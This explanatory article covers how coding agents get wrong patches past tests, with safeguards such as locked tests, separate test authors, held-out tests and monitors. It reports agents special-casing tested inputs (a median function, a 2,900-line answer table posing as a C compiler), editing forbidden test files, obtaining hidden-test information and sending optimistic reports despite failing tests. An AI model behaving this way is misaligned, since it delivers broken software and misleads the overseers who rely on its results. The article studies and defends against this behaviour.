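An invented mutant may be too easy for a test to catch, or may contain a mistake that no agent would make. A wrong fix from an actual agent run avoids both problems. Rajan had 324 such fixes, taken from 5,016 recorded runs in an agent's training data. With one of these fixes, a program registered only 400 components for highlighting different programming languages instead of 589.

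Rajan's system wrote tests that distinguish 290 of the 324 fixes judged wrong from their reference fixes. Some of the other 34 may be wrong in ways that are hard to test, and others may not be wrong, because models made all the judgements and no person checked them.

The approach also works on newer data, though wrong fixes were rarer there. An audit of 384 successful runs from a training collection published by NVIDIA cost $2.51 in total. The reviewing models found 9 wrong fixes, and the system wrote a working test for each.

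Rajan also used rule-based mutation, but on outputs instead of programs. In some scientific benchmarks, an agent produces a table or a set of measurements and a script grades it. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 such tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or inserting invalid values. When he ran the real grading scripts on the corrupted outputs, five of the 40 scripts accepted clearly wrong answers. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table in which every location had been replaced with "not a number". Attacks by a language model had found none of these five weaknesses. The same method would work for any test that compares a program's output with a saved copy, and it needs no language model.

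### Stricter tests and correct fixes

Every method so far rewards a test for rejecting more programs, so a test can score higher by rejecting correct ones. This happened in CoHarden. Its first tests, written before any fix, were fail-to-pass on 83.3% of the 433 tasks. After the agent had finished tightening them, the figure was 78.9%, a net loss of about 19 tasks. Lu and colleagues saw a similar tension across models, where the tests that rejected the most wrong patches were often not the ones that accepted the most correct ones.

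Running the tests on the reference fix catches the worst cases, but it tries only one correct program. Rajan's results for DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer assignments, illustrate this limit. After finding 12 wrong patches on 8 tasks, Rajan wrote new tests that reject all 12 and accept the reference fix, then ran them on all 437 patches that had passed the official tests for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31 patches, including the 12 known wrong ones. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could be wrong fixes or correct fixes that differ harmlessly from the reference.

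Equivalent mutants, a nuisance elsewhere, could help here. A programmer can ask a model to rewrite a working fix without changing what users see, for example by renaming a helper function or merging it into its caller, and then run the new tests on the result. A good test passes on every such rewrite. T5 fails when the helper function it imports disappears, which exposes it without a reference fix. But a rewrite that preserves behaviour can't expose a test that requires one of several acceptable behaviours, such as the exact wording of an error message. To catch that, somebody has to produce a second correct fix that behaves differently, or read the assertion and decide whether the issue requires it.

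## Agents that optimise against the test

Fail-first validation shows that a test fails on one program, the unchanged code. An agent optimising to pass the test then searches for any changed version that passes. The earlier failure rules out only versions that behave exactly like the old code on the test.

T3 asserts that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) equals 2.5. It fails on the buggy version for the reported reason and passes on the reference fix. It also passes on this patch:

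```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 2.5
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

This is special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right answer only on the inputs a test uses. The function still returns 30 instead of 25 for [10, 20, 30, 40]. The pass-to-pass tests can't detect this because the function runs the old code for every other list.

Nobody trying to repair the function would write this by accident, so T3 is fairly good evidence about an honest attempt. But an agent that only wants to pass T3 doesn't need to know what a median is, since the test contains both the input and the answer. Hiding the test's code doesn't help much if the agent still sees the failure message, which shows that 3 does not equal 2.5.

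### Trying until something passes

A wrong patch can also pass the test without special-casing if the agent makes enough attempts. Suppose each wrong patch independently has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that all *n* wrong patches fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Wrong attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
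| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The agent stops at the first pass, so a reviewer sees one pass and may never learn about the nine failures before it. Ten attempts would lower the probability that a passing patch is correct from 0.93 to about 0.7, using the prior of 0.6 from the earlier Bayes calculation.

Real attempts are not independent. An agent that misreads the issue may write nearly the same patch ten times and fail ten times, so the true chance could be lower than in the table. It could also be higher, because the agent learns more about what the test checks from each failure message. These messages also help an honest agent find the correct fix, which is why teams allow retries.

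### Wrong patches on request

Rajan measured how often a model can get a wrong patch past the tests when instructed to. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. All 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so each had fail-to-pass tests. A patch also had to pass the pass-to-pass tests.

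Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the same instructions and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A rate like this therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the tests.

Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference fix. For each task, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the patch's results with those of the reference fix. Some differences may be harmless, because a correct fix can differ from the developers' own. If only differences on inputs stated in the issue count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

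The attacker also saw an excerpt from the reference fix, which an ordinary agent lacks. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, partly because the model often wrote the correct fix while trying to avoid it. Of its 91 passing patches in those runs, 28 matched the reference fix apart from trivial details. For a small bug, the correct fix may be the shortest patch that passes, in which case an agent gains nothing by cheating.

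Better tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but, like the special-cased median, it hard-coded the tested cases, using a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### What agents submit when nobody asks them to cheat

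Those rates measure what the tests allow. To learn what agents do in ordinary work, Rajan first checked some of the training runs that produced the 324 wrong fixes. Other researchers had kept each run because its patch passed the task's tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes and found that 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the issue describes. A model that reviewed the 169 judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and most of the others to be harmless. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more. No person checked the verdicts, so a range of about 6% to 11% is safer than the single figure of 6.9%.

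Some of the 60 patches special-cased the test. One skipped the exact location in the data that the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned prepared answers. Others were ordinary bad repairs, such as one that left a login service without some of its security checks. A model trained on these runs learns that both kinds of patch are good.

Wrong passes may be rarer on current benchmarks. Rajan's 12 wrong DeepSWE patches came from 1,344 passing patches by five leading models, a rate of 0.9%. This is a lower bound, because a patch was counted only if it differed from the reference fix on a stated requirement and was judged wrong in three model reviews. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, which used different runs and a different rule, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined. These estimates are too far apart to establish the true rate.

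#### Passing every part and failing the whole

The difference between passing the tests and doing the job can be much larger when an agent writes a whole program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent received a specification, some stubs to fill in and a visible test suite that checked each feature separately. A held-out suite then tested the same features in combination, as a user would use them, without adding requirements. Since the agent started from stubs, nearly every visible test should have failed at first.

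Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of held-out tests passed from the share of visible tests passed, and found that this gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones.

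In the most blatant case, an agent writing a C compiler produced a program that did no compiling. The agent had worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

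Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but they found few deliberate exploits. A more typical failure was a database that could select, join and group records, but not in the same query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, so its user would have a database that didn't work despite passing its tests. The agent may not have been gaming the tests, since making features work together is also harder than writing them one at a time.

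### When the test contradicts the instructions

An agent may also receive a test that failed first but is wrong, like T4, which expects a median of 2. The honest response is to leave the test failing and report the conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents make such tests pass instead. They altered the tests of existing benchmark tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, and told the agents that the instructions take priority. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept an altered test only if it failed on both the unchanged code and the reference fix, as T4 does.

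In one version of the experiment, Zhong and colleagues changed a single expected value in the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of these SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short exercises. It may sometimes have taken the altered value for a requirement it had overlooked. That explanation doesn't apply to the second version, in which two assertions contradict each other, yet GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks.

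When a single value was wrong, OpenAI's models cheated mostly by special-casing the tested input, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. A few patches interfered with the test's comparison.

Retries made matters slightly worse. Letting an agent submit several times raised the average pass rate across models from 33% to 38% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, and from 80% to 83% on the unaltered ones. The increase on the contradictory tasks is much smaller than we would expect from the hypothetical 10%. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

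#### How much the treatment of cheating can matter

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Xu and Wu used for their main experiment. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

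| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The range does show that a pass rate means little until someone has decided which passes to accept as genuine. It doesn't show how often a supposedly repaired bug remains, because METR's tasks are not bug repairs with fail-first tests.

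### A failing test made to order

In all these cases, someone other than the agent chose the test. Some teams, such as Bun's maintainers, require each fix to come with a test that fails without it, so the agent writes both the fix and the test. An agent can satisfy this rule by testing any feature its patch adds, even one unrelated to the bug.

Suppose the patch only adds a docstring (text describing the function) to `median`, leaving the calculation unchanged, and the agent writes a test that checks for the docstring. The test fails on the buggy version and passes on the patched one. Because it fails at its assertion, a filter that removes tests with import errors doesn't exclude it. Any other difference that a test can detect would work too, so an agent can produce such a test for a patch that fixes nothing.

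Xu and Wu's candidate-specific checks depended on the agent's own patch in a similar way. But their agents had no rule to satisfy, so the share of such checks doesn't show how often an agent would write one just to pass a gate. Reading the failure message is a good defence, because a message about a missing description has nothing to do with a median of 3.

### Safeguards and what they cost

No single safeguard deals with all of this. Some stop the agent from tampering with the test, and others make it harder for a wrong patch to pass an intact test.

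#### Test files the agent cannot edit

Instructing an agent not to change the tests is not enough. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 193 Python projects whose tests pass with the Python and library versions of their time but fail with current ones. Agents had to make the tests pass again by changing the source code, and they were told not to change the tests.

Four systems, each running a different model in Claude Code, got the tests to pass in 37% to 51% of the projects. When Lin and colleagues removed the agents' edits to test files and reran the tests, only 20% to 24% of the projects still passed. For GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's Codex, 96% of the projects that had passed still did.

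Lin and colleagues also reran two of the models with software that blocked test edits while the agent worked. GLM-5 had depended on such edits in 54 projects, and with the block it repaired 19 of them by changing only the source. Kimi K2.5 did the same in 24 of its 43. The agents could have repaired the source in these projects the first time, but changing the test was easier. Some of the gain may be luck, because each model made only one attempt per condition and a second attempt can succeed by chance.

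Locking tests also prevents some legitimate changes. About 90% of the forbidden edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an outdated testing library, and human maintainers changed tests in 9.9% of comparable fixes. A team that locks its tests therefore needs a person who can approve exceptions. The lock should also cover anything else that affects the result, such as the grading software.

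Making tests read-only does not stop an agent from special-casing them. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

#### A check that the agent doesn't run

An agent's account of its tests is also unreliable. Lin and colleagues estimate that in 32% to 76% of failed runs, depending on the system, the agent's final message was optimistic although the tests were visibly failing. The estimate is rough because it comes from a keyword search that they corrected with a sample of 30 runs. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as testing the wrong copy of the code.

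The harness, the software that runs the agent, can do the check instead. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that accepts a test only if it fails cleanly on the buggy version. The harness then freezes the test and the command that runs it, and uses them to check every patch.

The agent can't rewrite the test after seeing its patch fail, and it never supplies the test result. Xu and Wu found that the extra runs take little time, so most of the effort probably goes into building and maintaining the harness.

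#### Different authors for the test and the fix

ExecCritic also separates the two jobs. One agent writes the test from the issue and the buggy code without seeing any patch, and another writes the patch and cannot change the test. Tao and colleagues kept the same repair agent, which ran on a small open model called Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and varied the source of its tests on SWE-bench Verified:

| Who wrote the tests | Issues with a valid fail-to-pass test, judged by the reference fix | Issues solved |
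|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | 61.2% |
| the same small model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| the small model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| the project's developers | all | 69.4% |

Every generated test that reached the repair agent had failed on the buggy version, but the untrained model's tests still did more harm than good, presumably because the agent changed correct patches to pass tests that checked for the wrong behaviour. Having a separate author write the tests is therefore a safeguard only if the tests are good.

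The separate author doesn't have to be a different model. When GPT-5.6-sol did both jobs, the share of issues solved rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Tao and colleagues suggest that issues there involve more behaviours than a set of tests focused on one behaviour can cover.

Separation requires a second agent run for each issue, plus any revisions. With the trained versions of both agents, 120 runs revised their patches, taking an average of 13 more turns. Tao and colleagues did not check whether using the same computing time another way would have helped as much.

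The agents can still misread the issue in the same way. The harness also allows up to five revisions and submits the first patch that passes. If each of six wrong patches had the hypothetical 10% chance of passing, there would be a 47% chance of submitting one.

*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a stricter separation. Its test-writing agent first confirms that at least one test fails on the buggy code. It then tells the patch-writing agent only which tests passed or failed, without showing the tests' code or assertions. This makes T3 very hard to special-case, because the patch-writing agent knows neither the list nor the answer. However, an honest agent also loses useful information, such as that the function returned 3.

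If the same failure keeps happening, the test-writing agent considers whether its expectation is wrong. This could rescue a correct patch from T4, but it could also weaken a correct test, so any revised test should have to fail on the buggy version again.

#### Tests the agent never sees

Held-out tests are the most direct way to catch special-casing. If a reviewer runs median([10, 20, 30, 40]) after the agent has submitted, the patch that recognises only [1, 2, 3, 4] fails. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut passes on their contradictory tasks to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks because they had lost the feedback. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent some tests it can read but not edit, and to hold back others until the end.

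A held-out test stays useful only if the agent can't keep retrying against it. If the harness reports each failure and lets the agent resubmit, ten attempts raise the invented 10% chance to 65% again, even if the agent never reads the test. To prevent this strictly, a team must either discard a patch that fails or write new held-out tests before the next attempt, and both take a lot of work.

Tests hidden from the agent must also be inaccessible to it. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model obtain information about a task's hidden tests.

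Trying the program in realistic use is another kind of held-out test. Lin and colleagues did this with 34 abandoned Python projects whose tests passed after an agent's repair. Only 22 worked. In 12 of those, a search found no new bugs and the patch addressed the original incompatibility.

#### Inputs that change from run to run

An agent can memorise any fixed list of inputs, as the 2,900-line table shows, so it helps to generate new ones for each run. It is hard to know the right answers for new inputs, but for median the harness can check a relationship between two results instead. If it adds the same number to every entry in a list, the median should rise by that number.

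The special-cased function fails this check. It returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but after adding 10 to each entry it returns 13 instead of 12.5. The original buggy function passes, because it returns 3 and then 13. Fail-first validation would therefore reject this test as non-discriminating, even though it makes T3 much harder to cheat. A team that wants to use such tests must accept them alongside a fail-first test instead of requiring each one to fail on the buggy version.

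Few experiments seem to have tested repair agents with inputs that change every time. The closest evidence is Rajan's use of 6 to 12 extra inputs per task. Among Sonnet 4's passing patches, 20 came from tasks where the model had done more than copy the reference fix, and 18 of these behaved differently from the reference fix on the extra inputs. The method cost only about 5 cents per patch when Rajan applied it to the training data, but it also flagged many patches. In 530 of the 873 runs, the patch and the reference fix differed on at least one input, and the first review judged only 60 patches wrong. Rajan also had reference fixes to compare with, which a team fixing a new bug would not have.

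Showing the agent a wider range of tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

#### A way to stop, and a record of the run

An agent that must keep working until the test passes has no good option when the test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to end a run by asking for human help. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, this option lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

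The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents pass flawed tests. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

The harness can also record everything the agent does and look for shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that a model learned shortcuts in training, such as looking up the original fix, even though the team had checked that each task's tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The team then added a monitor that tracked the model's actions and lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour.

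Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure these results, so a passing run with a shortcut the monitor missed would count as a pass without one. To limit this, the team regularly reviewed new runs and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor.

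Zhong and colleagues found that language models reviewing agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short exercises, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where an agent changes several files in a real project.
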